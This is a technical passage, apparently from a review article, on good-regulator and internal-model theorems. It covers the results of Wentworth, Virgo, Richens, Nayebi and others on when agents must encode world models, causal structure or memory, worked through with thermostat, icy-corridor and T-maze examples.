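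A researcher who uses such a theorem to make predictions about real systems must also show that the selection process finds the best agents, or comes close, and that it imposes the penalties the theorem assumes. In Wentworth's theorem, one of those penalties is on memory use. If training rewards only performance, a network can keep unused information in its memory without penalty, and the theorem's prediction of an exact match with the posterior no longer follows.

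### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulation by feedback, in which a regulator responds to errors after they occur. A cow's brain can trigger heat production when the blood cools, but they preferred regulation through sensors in the skin, which let the cow respond to icy air before its blood temperature falls. Yet control theorists have proved some of the most exact results about internal models for feedback regulators.

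Suppose a room loses heat at a constant but unknown rate. If the heater's output is proportional to the error in temperature, the output drops to zero when the temperature is right, and the room cools again. To hold the temperature exactly, the controller must keep supplying the right constant output when there is no error. An *integrator* does this by keeping a running total of past errors. Once the error disappears, the total stops changing and the heater stays at the level it has reached.

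An integrator can generate any constant signal, so in this sense it is a model of a constant disturbance. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes the general *internal model principle*: a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that can generate all of them. If the room's heat loss followed a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

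The principle has different versions, each a theorem with its own conditions. In the 1970s Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems. They required the controller to keep working even if the system it controls changed. Sontag explains that some such condition is necessary because a system whose output is always zero never makes an error, yet contains no model. Sontag instead requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input. One published set of equations for how *E. coli* bacteria adapt to a steady level of a chemical meets this requirement and contains an integrator.

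*Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) proves a later version for a broad class of linear systems. A controller that stabilises such a system regulates it robustly if and only if it includes a suitable internal model of the signals' source. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) derives this requirement from the target signals that the controller must track, and warns that the requirement may be too strong when the controller only has to cancel disturbances.

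Here the regulator must contain a particular piece of machinery, which the 1970 theorem does not require. But that machinery models the source of the signals, not the room, and it is required only under certain conditions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract version that drops linearity. This version assumes that once the system is on target, the controller's internal state evolves without further input, which rules out controllers that have to keep responding to noise. The standard conclusion also requires that, on target, the state of the environment determine the state of everything else, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues find hard to justify.

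### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Several of the same researchers have proved a theorem that needs neither assumption. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers any deterministic agent that exchanges actions and sensor readings with a deterministic environment in discrete steps. An observer chooses a *good set* of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set*, which the combined system never leaves once inside.

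For example, suppose a thermostat reads the temperature once a minute. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24 degrees or above and on at 20 or below, and the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25. In its normal cycle, just after each reading, the room is at 20 to 23 degrees if the heater is on and at 21 to 24 if it is off. These combinations of temperature and heater state form a regulating set.

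An observer can now treat the thermostat as having beliefs. Writing K for the regulating set, x for the agent's state and y for the environment's, the agent in state x believes that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ K }.

While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 to 23 degrees. A minute of heating should change this to 21 to 24, and a reading of 22 should then narrow it to exactly 22. But the heater stays on, so the belief goes back to 20 to 23. The definition allows this because an agent may forget information as long as it never rules out the true state.

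Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way that always imply it is meeting its goal. Most of the proof is rewriting one definition as the other. It doesn't show that the thermostat contains a list of temperatures. Another observer could start from a larger regulating set (19 to 24 degrees when the heater is on, 20 to 25 when it is off) and attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

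Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has one state and does nothing, but it holds the door, so the theorem attributes to it a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. They present the doorstop as a case that any theorem about all good regulators must accommodate. A system can therefore have a model in their sense without making any internal distinctions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals requires more, because the policy itself must determine approximate transition probabilities.

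*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) defines a model by shared information instead of beliefs. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator makes a shorter description of the world possible. Ruffini measures regulation by Δ, the number of bits by which the regulator reduces the complexity of the world's output. Given that output, the probability of a particular world and regulator is at most C · 2^(M−Δ), where M is the information they share and C is a constant. Each missing bit of shared information halves this limit. But the probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs, so the theorem makes some regulators unlikely without excluding them. For example, a regulator that only holds down the world's off switch can turn a very complicated output into a constant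 one while sharing almost no information with the world.

### Robots without models and tables without structure

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that intelligent behaviour needs a central model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes machines built from independent activities that run in parallel. Each activity senses and acts on the world directly, and communicates little with the others. Brooks's mobile robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

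Brooks's robots are good evidence against the slogan that every good regulator must build a model. They don't contradict Wentworth's theorem, which applies when information arrives early and is no longer available when the agent decides. Like the corridor robot whose camera faces the door, they can look again instead of remembering. They still need some internal signal that differs between a wall and an open doorway, if only for a moment.

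A lookup table raises a different objection, because it can reproduce the behaviour of a system that does have a model. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still process information differently. Block's example is a machine that converses by finding each reply in an enormous stored list. Block concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the relevant fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

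For a regulator, the lookup table would list an action for every possible history of observations. A theorem that assumes only optimal behaviour must also cover this table, just as it must cover the one for tic-tac-toe, so no such theorem can show that a regulator must have a compact model.

But the table still encodes the forced distinctions. If one history requires signal A and another requires signal B, their entries must differ. A table indexed by whole histories distinguishes every history from every other, which is far more than the task needs. However, it has no internal state shared by all the histories in which the door is red. A researcher could change one entry to alter one response, but could not alter the responses to all those histories by changing "red" to "green" in a single place.

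Such a table is also huge, needing 10²⁰ rows for ten possible readings at each of twenty steps. A storage limit would exclude it, which is why Wentworth's theorem can establish more about an agent's memory than a purely behavioural theorem can. But that limit covers only what the agent carries from the first round of information to the second. The rule that turns each photograph into a stored code could itself be a lookup table.

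## Many goals and changing environments: what a general agent must know

A robot whose only task is to leave the corridor can step forward in every cell without knowing where its other moves would take it. Wentworth's agent has to remember evidence about the state of the world, but not how its actions change that state. An agent that must achieve many different goals can ignore fewer of its actions' effects, because almost any effect will matter to some goal. Richens and colleagues use this idea to prove that the policy of an agent that does well enough at enough goals determines approximate transition probabilities.

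### Goals of depth n

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the state exactly. It gets a goal instead of rewards, and it chooses each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far.

The simplest goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these as subgoals in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

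The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent. The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy.

Because goals can refer to individual states, an agent can't merge most of the states it could merge for a single task. But if every goal referred only to rows, a robot that stored only its row could do as well as one that knew its exact cell. So the theorem assumes a list of states, and the agent has to distinguish them because the goals refer to them.

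### A bet that reveals a probability

Suppose one cell in the corridor is icy. When the robot tries to step forward from it, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. Someone who doesn't know this probability can find it by giving the robot goals of the following form, for different values of k:

*Either send signal A now, then try the icy step ten times and succeed at most k times, or send signal B now, then try it ten times and succeed more than k times.*

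The signals only commit the robot to one alternative. It can always return to the icy cell between tries, with no time limit. Its chance of success therefore depends only on which signal it sends and on the probability of the icy step.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Optimal signal | Signals allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | B | B |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B | B |
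| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B | A or B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A | A or B |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A at k = 3, the median number of successes. The median is always within one of the average, which here is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so an observer who knows only which signals the robot sends can conclude that the probability is near 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it can switch only at k = 2, 3 or 4.

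The observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that does this from the policy alone. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each goal, so the robot never has to step onto the ice.

The robot also has to commit before the first try, so it can't learn from the tries. The theorem therefore concerns what the policy contains at the start. An agent that could experiment before committing might begin with no model and build one as it went.

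### How accurate the model must be

Let P be the true probability and N the number of tries. Each try adds two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the initial signal adds one more, so the depth n is 2N + 1. The switch can't come far above or below the average number of successes, NP, because there one bet would be much better than the other. A standard inequality about the tails of a distribution puts the switch within √(NP(1−P)/(1−δ)) of NP. Dividing by N and writing the result in terms of depth gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

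|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101 (fifty tries), the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the bound. For near-optimal agents, Richens and colleagues derive a better estimate, whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Great depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, but maintains this up to depth 10,001, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.02. The policy determines the probability exactly when an outcome always or never follows an action, because one of the two bets is then certain to fail. A constant policy satisfies the good regulator theorem but fails here, since a robot that always sends A does very badly when k is small.

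### Rare events and one-step goals

Suppose the icy step succeeds only once in a hundred tries. The chance of no success in fifty tries is then 0.61, so "at most k" is the better bet for every k. An optimal robot sends A every time, as it would if the step never succeeded. The bound allows for this, because at depth 101 it permits an error of 0.014 when P is 0.01, which is more than P itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or some tolerance for failure may not have to learn rare transitions.

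However, the goals can force an agent to act as if a rare transition is possible, even when these bets don't force it to know how rare the transition is. Suppose the transition is the only way into a room that the agent must eventually reach. An agent that keeps trying is certain to get in, while one that treats the transition as impossible may never get there.

With one-step goals, even common transitions can stay unknown. Suppose every goal is to be in one of a given set of states after the next action. The agent needs to know which action makes this most likely, but not how likely it is. If it prefers action A to action B, A's chance of success is at least as high as B's, but either chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The two could also be equal, in which case every choice is optimal. Richens and colleagues use this possibility to construct the uninformative one-step agent mentioned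 earlier. The goals with many tries are more revealing because the agent has to compare an action's success rate with a number, k out of N, instead of with another action's rate.

### An experiment with agents that broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. To extract the agents' models, they used a simpler set of bets, which compare a run of one outcome with a run of the other, at depths from 10 to 600.

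The agents failed completely at some goals however much experience they had, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked fairly well. With 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then hardly changed. The method can therefore recover a good model from an agent that fails the worst-case standard, as long as its average regret is low.

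These model-based agents planned with transition probabilities estimated from their own experience, although the recovery method used only their choices. Errors in the agents' estimates probably explain why the recovery error levelled off. Ten thousand steps give about a hundred tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from a hundred tries leaves an average error of about 0.03. The remaining recovery error is about as large as the error that would be expected in the agents' own models. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

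### Agents that randomise

A robot that tosses a coin to choose between signals A and B, then carries out the tries, wins half the time whatever k is. No robot's chance of winning can exceed 1, so the coin-tosser's chance is always at least half the best possible. It therefore meets the standard for δ = 0.5 without any information about the ice. For this reason, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomising agents only for δ below one half.

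Under that condition the agent must still favour the better bet whenever the two are far enough apart, so the switch remains visible in its probabilities. But the guarantee is weaker. With fifty tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the error can reach 0.18, compared with 0.09 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives in each goal. "At most 25 successes in 50 tries" covers hundreds of trillions of sequences of successes and failures, and the original proof treats each one as a separate alternative. Cifuentes uses goals with just two alternatives, such as one success or three failures in a row. If P is 0.3, a single success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). Longer runs narrow the range for P further, and for deterministic agents the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

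These goals are simpler to write down but much harder to achieve. The chance of fifty successes in a row at even odds is less than one in 10¹⁵. The standard is relative, so the agent must still choose well between two alternatives when both are almost certain to fail. An agent trained on goals that it sometimes achieves would have little reason to learn to do this.

### Agents that do well on average

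Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret and allows random policies. The proof relates regret to the chance of taking the worse bet. If the two bets have 80 and 20 per cent chances of winning, always taking the worse one gives a regret of 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 can take it at most 13 per cent of the time. If the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, the same regret allows the worse bet 55 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore prevents an agent from often choosing the worse bet when the odds are lopsided. An observer can estimate the transition probability by adding up how often the agent bets on "more than k" across all values of k.

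Nayebi's theorem bounds the average error over all transitions. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the goals involve more tries, but another part is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with more tries. Because the bound applies only to the average, an agent can satisfy it and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

The average weights every combination of state, action and outcome equally, and in a large environment most combinations are very unlikely or impossible, so low average regret is easy to achieve. With 1,000 states, an agent that always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of only about 0.001. The model recovered from its bets gives every transition a probability of zero, but its average error is also about 0.001, because the true probabilities of the 1,000 possible outcomes of each action add up to 1. The theorem holds even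 though the agent knows nothing about how its environment works. Low average regret is much stronger evidence of a model if the tests concentrate on transitions that occur.

### Knowing only part of the world

Most real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) restricts the theorem to an agent's *affordances*, the combinations of state and action in which the action does what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to it, but not for one across the room. An agent that is good at tasks built from its affordances must encode the outcomes of those affordances, but needn't encode what happens if it reaches for a distant block.

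They also let the agent fail badly at a small share of tasks. Suppose its chance of success is more than 0.1 below the best possible on at most one task in twenty. With a hundred tries per task, there is then at most a 3 per cent chance that a recovered probability is wrong by more than about 0.11. But the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, and an agent that doesn't know about the ice would probably fail many of the bets about it together.

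The experiments support using partial models for planning, but they don't test the theorem. In a simulated task with three blocks, a language model predicted the results of a robot's actions. When the search considered only actions that the language model had first listed as possible, it found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulations on average. Without this restriction, it found none within the limit of four.

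Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the original theorem's demand for uniform competence. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses actions using only its goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best one to achieve a single subgoal could be less than 1 per cent as likely to achieve 500 in a row. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem fixes a maximum depth, but it means that no such agent can qualify for the unlimited accuracy that the bound guarantees as depth grows with δ held fixed.

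Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. The original proof already allows this, since it needs only the bets about a transition to recover that transition's probability. Their own bets compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. An optimal agent with n tries switches where P equals (r + 1)/(n + 1), so 99 tries locate P to within 0.005. For other agents, with δ below one half, the bound is

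|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. Near the switch, the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so an agent held to a tolerant standard can choose either. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the new bound never falls below 0.03, while the original bound is already 0.02 at n = 1,001. The new bound is better for shallow goals and nearly optimal agents.

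Their method also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify that the agent has the probability right, so it is a way to audit an agent rather than to learn about an unknown world. The original algorithm doesn't take the probability as an input, but someone still has to establish that the agent meets the standard, which requires knowing how well the best agent would do. For these bets, that depends on the probability in question. Someone could learn this by watching the agent's tries, but the tries would also reveal the probability directly.

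Competence can't be assumed, because the algorithm returns a number for any policy, even a meaningless one. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that older theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts at random. Finding a model or a set of beliefs that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned anything true.

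### When the environment changes

The earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep the same objective while their environment changes. It proves that low regret across enough changes requires a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

For example, suppose a door has a warning lamp beside it. The lamp is on half the time. When it is on, the door is jammed 90 per cent of the time, and when it is off, 10 per cent of the time. The lamp's circuit may lock the door, or a jam may switch on the lamp. The robot must choose between the door, which is worth 1 if free and 0 if jammed, and a detour worth 0.6. It must choose before it can see the lamp or the door, but it knows about any changes people have made to either.

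| | Chance the door is free normally | With the lamp forced on | With the lamp forced off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp locks the door | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A jam lights the lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under normal conditions, the robot should take the detour in both worlds. If someone forces the lamp off, it should take the door in the first world and the detour in the second. A robot that chooses well under both conditions must therefore respond differently in the two worlds, even though the lamp and the door normally have identical statistics in each.

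An observer can calculate probabilities from the agent's choices under mixtures of changes, as with the bets on the icy step. Suppose someone holds the door free with probability r and otherwise forces the lamp on. As r rises, the best choice switches from the detour to the door, at r = 0.56 in the first world and r = 0.2 in the second. From the switching point, the observer can calculate the chance that the door is free when the lamp is forced on, which is 0.1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second.

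Richens and Everitt generalise this to any finite number of variables. A *local intervention* changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it, shifting it or swapping "on" and "off". From the optimal policies under all local interventions and random mixtures of them, an observer can work out the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility. If the agent has some regret, the observer gets an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

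The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to all the relevant variables, including any that it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which fits diagnosis or prediction better than moving around a building. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" tasks. An exception occurs when one variable changes how widely another varies, but not its average, and only the average affects expected utility. Changing the first variable then never changes the best decision, so the agent doesn't have to know about it. Such exceptions depend on exact coincidences, which a slight change to the probabilities would usually remove.

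### New goals and new environments

The two theorems differ in what they require an agent to know. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, that change together. An agent that knows the probability of every combination of their next values under each action can plan for any goal about them. It doesn't need to know whether X affects Y within a time step or Y affects X, because almost any such table of probabilities fits both. So no collection of goals in the same environment can force the agent to know which is the cause.

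In the lamp example, suppose each day brings a new combination of lamp and door. The table would be enough for the robot to plan for goals such as reaching the door on a day when the lamp is on, or counting jams over a month, but not to predict what happens after someone disconnects the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

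The difference depends on what the agent can do. If one of the robot's actions is to disconnect the lamp, the table includes the results of doing so, which show whether the lamp locks the door. The many-goals theorem then implies that the agent must have this knowledge too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information, but leave open exactly how much of it an agent needs.

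Nayebi describes this information using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, low average regret on the bets gives approximate answers to questions of the form "what would happen if the agent did this now?" It does not give answers about what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

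Suppose a robot can send signal A or signal B, and each opens a stuck door half the time. In one world, a single hidden coin toss determines whether both signals would work or neither would. In another, each signal has its own toss. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so the same policies are optimal for every goal. But if the robot sends A and the door opens, B would also have worked in the first world, while in the second it would have had an even chance. You therefore can't tell which world the robot is in, even from an optimal policy. If nothing is random, the state and the action determine exactly what would have happened, so this problem doesn't arise.

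### Implied by the policy, but where and for what?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this if the claim is that a general agent must have the information in a model. It doesn't show that designers must build a model into the agent, or that the agent consults one. *Model-free* usually describes methods that train a policy without a separate component for predicting the environment, and the theorem doesn't rule out producing a general agent this way. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* also notes that people can regard a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

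A lookup table with an entry for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. Its responses to the bets about the icy step would imply a probability of about 0.3, but no single entry would contain that number. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent has a model in the weakest of the five senses of "represent", which concerns behaviour alone.

Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable neural network agent's internal activity must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of that activity. This is true only of the activity across many goals. For any one goal, the network only has to choose one action, and the difference between A and B is enough to do that. Information about the ice must be somewhere in the network's weights and wiring, but it needn't be active while the robot is doing something else. A probe that doesn't detect the icy step's probability at that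 moment wouldn't refute the theorem.

The theorem also does not establish whether the agent plans. One robot might calculate the odds of each bet from a stored probability, while another might have learned the right signal for each k by trial and error. The same model can be derived from either policy. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its behaviour doesn't reveal what it knows, even though a probe might still find the model.

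Another fair objection is that the bets test almost directly whether an agent knows the transition probabilities, so it is unsurprising that an agent that passes knows them. The result still matters because many ordinary tasks also involve comparing two probabilities. The maintenance robot does this when it chooses between a difficult repair and a search for an engineer. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also require a model, but they don't identify which everyday tasks would be enough.

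### Goals about states the agent can't see

All the many-goals results so far assume that the agent sees the state. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies still holds when the agent has only partial information about the state, or can't tell states apart at all. This seems impossible, since a robot that can't tell the icy cell from any other could hardly know when it was standing on ice.

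This is because the goals still refer to the true states, and the robot has unlimited time. It can send A or B and then move at random. Sooner or later it will have tried the icy step ten times, and someone who can see the true states could count its successes. The robot may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It has to know how likely the icy step is to succeed in order to choose the right signal, but it doesn't have to recognise the ice.

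Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. If goals referred only to observations, the agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities. For example, an agent whose observations are always the same could be optimal at every such goal without knowing anything about the states behind them.

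## Hidden states: what an agent must remember

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the world has a state that changes with the agent's actions, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state. Several states can produce the same observation. To tell them apart, the agent may need its *history*, the sequence of everything it has observed and done, because the observation that matters sometimes came much earlier.

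### A cue at the start of a maze

The usual example is the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001. In the version described in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the reward at the far end is up or down. The cue appears only in that first cell. The other corridor cells all look alike, and the junction looks the same wherever the reward is.

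A history that began with an "up" cue and one that began with a "down" cue can both end at the junction with the same last observation, but their best actions differ. If the agent's memory is also the same, the agent must go up with the same probability q in both cases. It then finds the reward with probability q after one cue and 1 − q after the other, which averages to one half for any q. An agent that always finds the reward must therefore reach the junction in different memory states after the two cues.

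### Keeping the cue while it changes nothing

The agent must remember the cue at every step along the corridor, even though the best move there is forward after either cue. It computes each memory state from the previous one, its last action and its new observation. If its memories after the two cues became the same in the fifth cell, it would choose its next move in the same way, see the same thing and form the same memory in the sixth cell, and so on up to the junction. It would then be unable to tell which cue it had seen when it needed to choose a turn.

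This argument assumes that the agent doesn't store the cue outside itself. Suppose its only memory is a step counter. After an "up" cue it sets off immediately, and after a "down" cue it first spends one step bumping into the wall. It therefore reaches the junction one step later after a "down" cue, and can use the count to decide which way to turn. At any step its memory is the same after either cue, and only its position differs. This agent finds the reward every time, but it wastes a step after half the cues, so it isn't optimal if delay is penalised.

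*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least memory needed to imitate a given expert. In its main example, a robot arm sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then waits. Each cue has two equally likely values. During the wait, the expert acts the same way whatever the cues were, so choosing the current action takes no memory. But the robot must remember 2 bits until it grasps the object, 1 bit until it places it, and nothing afterwards. If it will see the slot cue again before the placement, it doesn't need to remember that cue during the wait.

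They call two histories compatible if both require the same current behaviour and stay compatible after anything that could follow both. In many tasks, compatibility sorts histories into groups, and any memory that lets an agent reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly must distinguish the groups wherever the current observation doesn't. In other tasks, one history is compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other, as in the middle cell of the room with two exits. Several equally small memories may then work. These results assume a fixed expert policy, so they don't cover the further freedom an agent has when several policies are optimal.

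### Beliefs are sufficient

An agent could also remember its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given its history. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If the cue in the T-maze is right nine times in ten, an "up" cue gives a belief of 0.9 that the reward is up.

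*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) explains that two histories with the same belief give the same probabilities for all future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions. An agent can therefore treat them alike without loss, which is the classical result that belief states suffice for optimal control. This result does not imply that an agent must distinguish histories with different beliefs.

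The robot that photographed the door, for instance, could store the same thing whether the chance of red was 90 or 60 per cent, if signal C was never available. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots, between a belief, which is enough to predict the reward under every reward function, and a memory, which "need only be sufficient for the policy".

*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) measures how much an agent loses by having too little memory. It compares the best possible controller with the best one that has B bits, and therefore at most 2ᴮ memory states. In the T-maze, one bit is enough to match the best possible controller, because the agent can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction and has to remember only the cue. Its full belief would also include how far along the corridor it was.

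A belief can include facts that no observation will ever reveal, such as the colour of the far side of a wall. A *predictive state* leaves such facts out, because it consists only of the probabilities of future observations under each possible course of action.

### Bets on future observations

To prove that some memory is necessary, Nayebi asks an agent to bet on what it would observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions and a set of outcomes that count as success, such as "walk to the junction, turn up and find the reward". The agent bets on success or failure, and the environment then carries out the actions. The *margin* m is the distance between the probability of success and one half, so a test that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a margin of 0.4.

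If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

As with Nayebi's bets on transitions, low regret rules out frequent mistakes only when the odds are lopsided. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.05 and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.4. With a margin of 0.4, the factor after w is 0.89, because an agent that always bets the wrong way wins 10 per cent of the time instead of 90. Nayebi's Theorem 2 then implies that the agent takes the worse side of those bets at most 11 per cent of the time.

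Theorem 5 applies this to memory. Suppose the agent in the maze with the 90 per cent cue must bet, at the junction, on whether turning up will lead to the reward. The probability that it will is 0.9 after an "up" cue and 0.1 after a "down" cue. An agent whose memory is the same after either cue must bet on success with the same probability q. It bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the "up" cue and q after the "down" cue, which averages one half. Its average regret on this test is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.44, and randomising can't reduce it.

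Other pairs of histories and other tests may not expose the problem, so Nayebi draws a pair and a test at random and counts how often the agent aliases two histories for which the test calls for opposite, confident bets. If this happens in half of the draws, the agent's regret averaged over all draws is at least about 0.22, so an agent with lower regret must do this in fewer than half.

But the agent may still alias some pairs. With a regret of 0.1, the bound allows affected pairs and tests to make up more than a fifth of the draws. The theorem also allows any form of memory, including a complete recording of the past. It does avoid the problem with Cifuentes's goals, which concern states that the agent may never recognise, because Nayebi's tests concern only observations. For the same reason, the tests don't require an agent to distinguish hidden states that never make an observable difference.

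### What the bets leave open

An agent can make every yes-or-no bet optimally without knowing the exact probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 proves this with a world that starts in one of two hidden states, the first with probability r and the second with probability 1 − r. Both look the same at first. From then on, whatever the agent does, it sees only zeros if the world started in the first state and only ones if it started in the second.

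Any test in this world has a success probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1, depending on which of the two series count as success. If r is more than one half, whether it is 0.6 or 0.9, the best bet is on success whenever the zeros count and on failure otherwise. An agent that remembers only that zeros are more likely therefore always makes the best bet, and nobody could work out r from its bets.

To make r matter, Nayebi changes the agent's choice to one between backing the test and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. Suppose there are ten tickets, whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. An optimal agent backs a test with a success probability of 0.9 against nine of them, and a test with a success probability of 0.6 against six. The share of tickets it turns down is thus an estimate of the test's success probability. In Wentworth's argument about what a regulator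 must store, the signal C that opened any door with a known probability served the same purpose.

Theorem 3 bounds the error for agents that aren't optimal. With K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

With ten tickets and no regret, each estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. A regret of 0.01 can raise the typical error to 0.15, and adding tickets hardly reduces it. With one ticket and no regret, the bound is one quarter, which allows an error of one half. The agent then reveals only whether the probability is above or below one half, as in Proposition 1.

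Theorem 4 goes further and shows how to recover the rule by which predictions change after each action and observation. It assumes that predictions for a few tests determine the predictions for all the others, and that they change by a linear rule. An observer estimates the predictions for these few tests after several different histories, estimates them again after one more step, and solves for the matrix that connects the two sets of estimates. The guarantee applies only if average regret is below about 0.2 per cent, even in the most favourable case with two tests, four actions and four observations. Nayebi expects the linear assumption to hold in restricted settings that can be reset, and recommends the ticket method for more open-ended ones.

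### Modules, regimes and emotion

Nayebi's Corollary 3, which follows from the bound on aliasing, concerns tests that fall into separate groups. Suppose 90 per cent of a robot's tests involve finding its way and 10 per cent involve opening locks. If its overall regret is low, it must remember the distinctions that matter within each group, although the guarantee is nine times weaker for locks. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". A single memory that mixed both kinds of information would also meet the condition, so the result doesn't show that the robot has separate parts for routes and locks.

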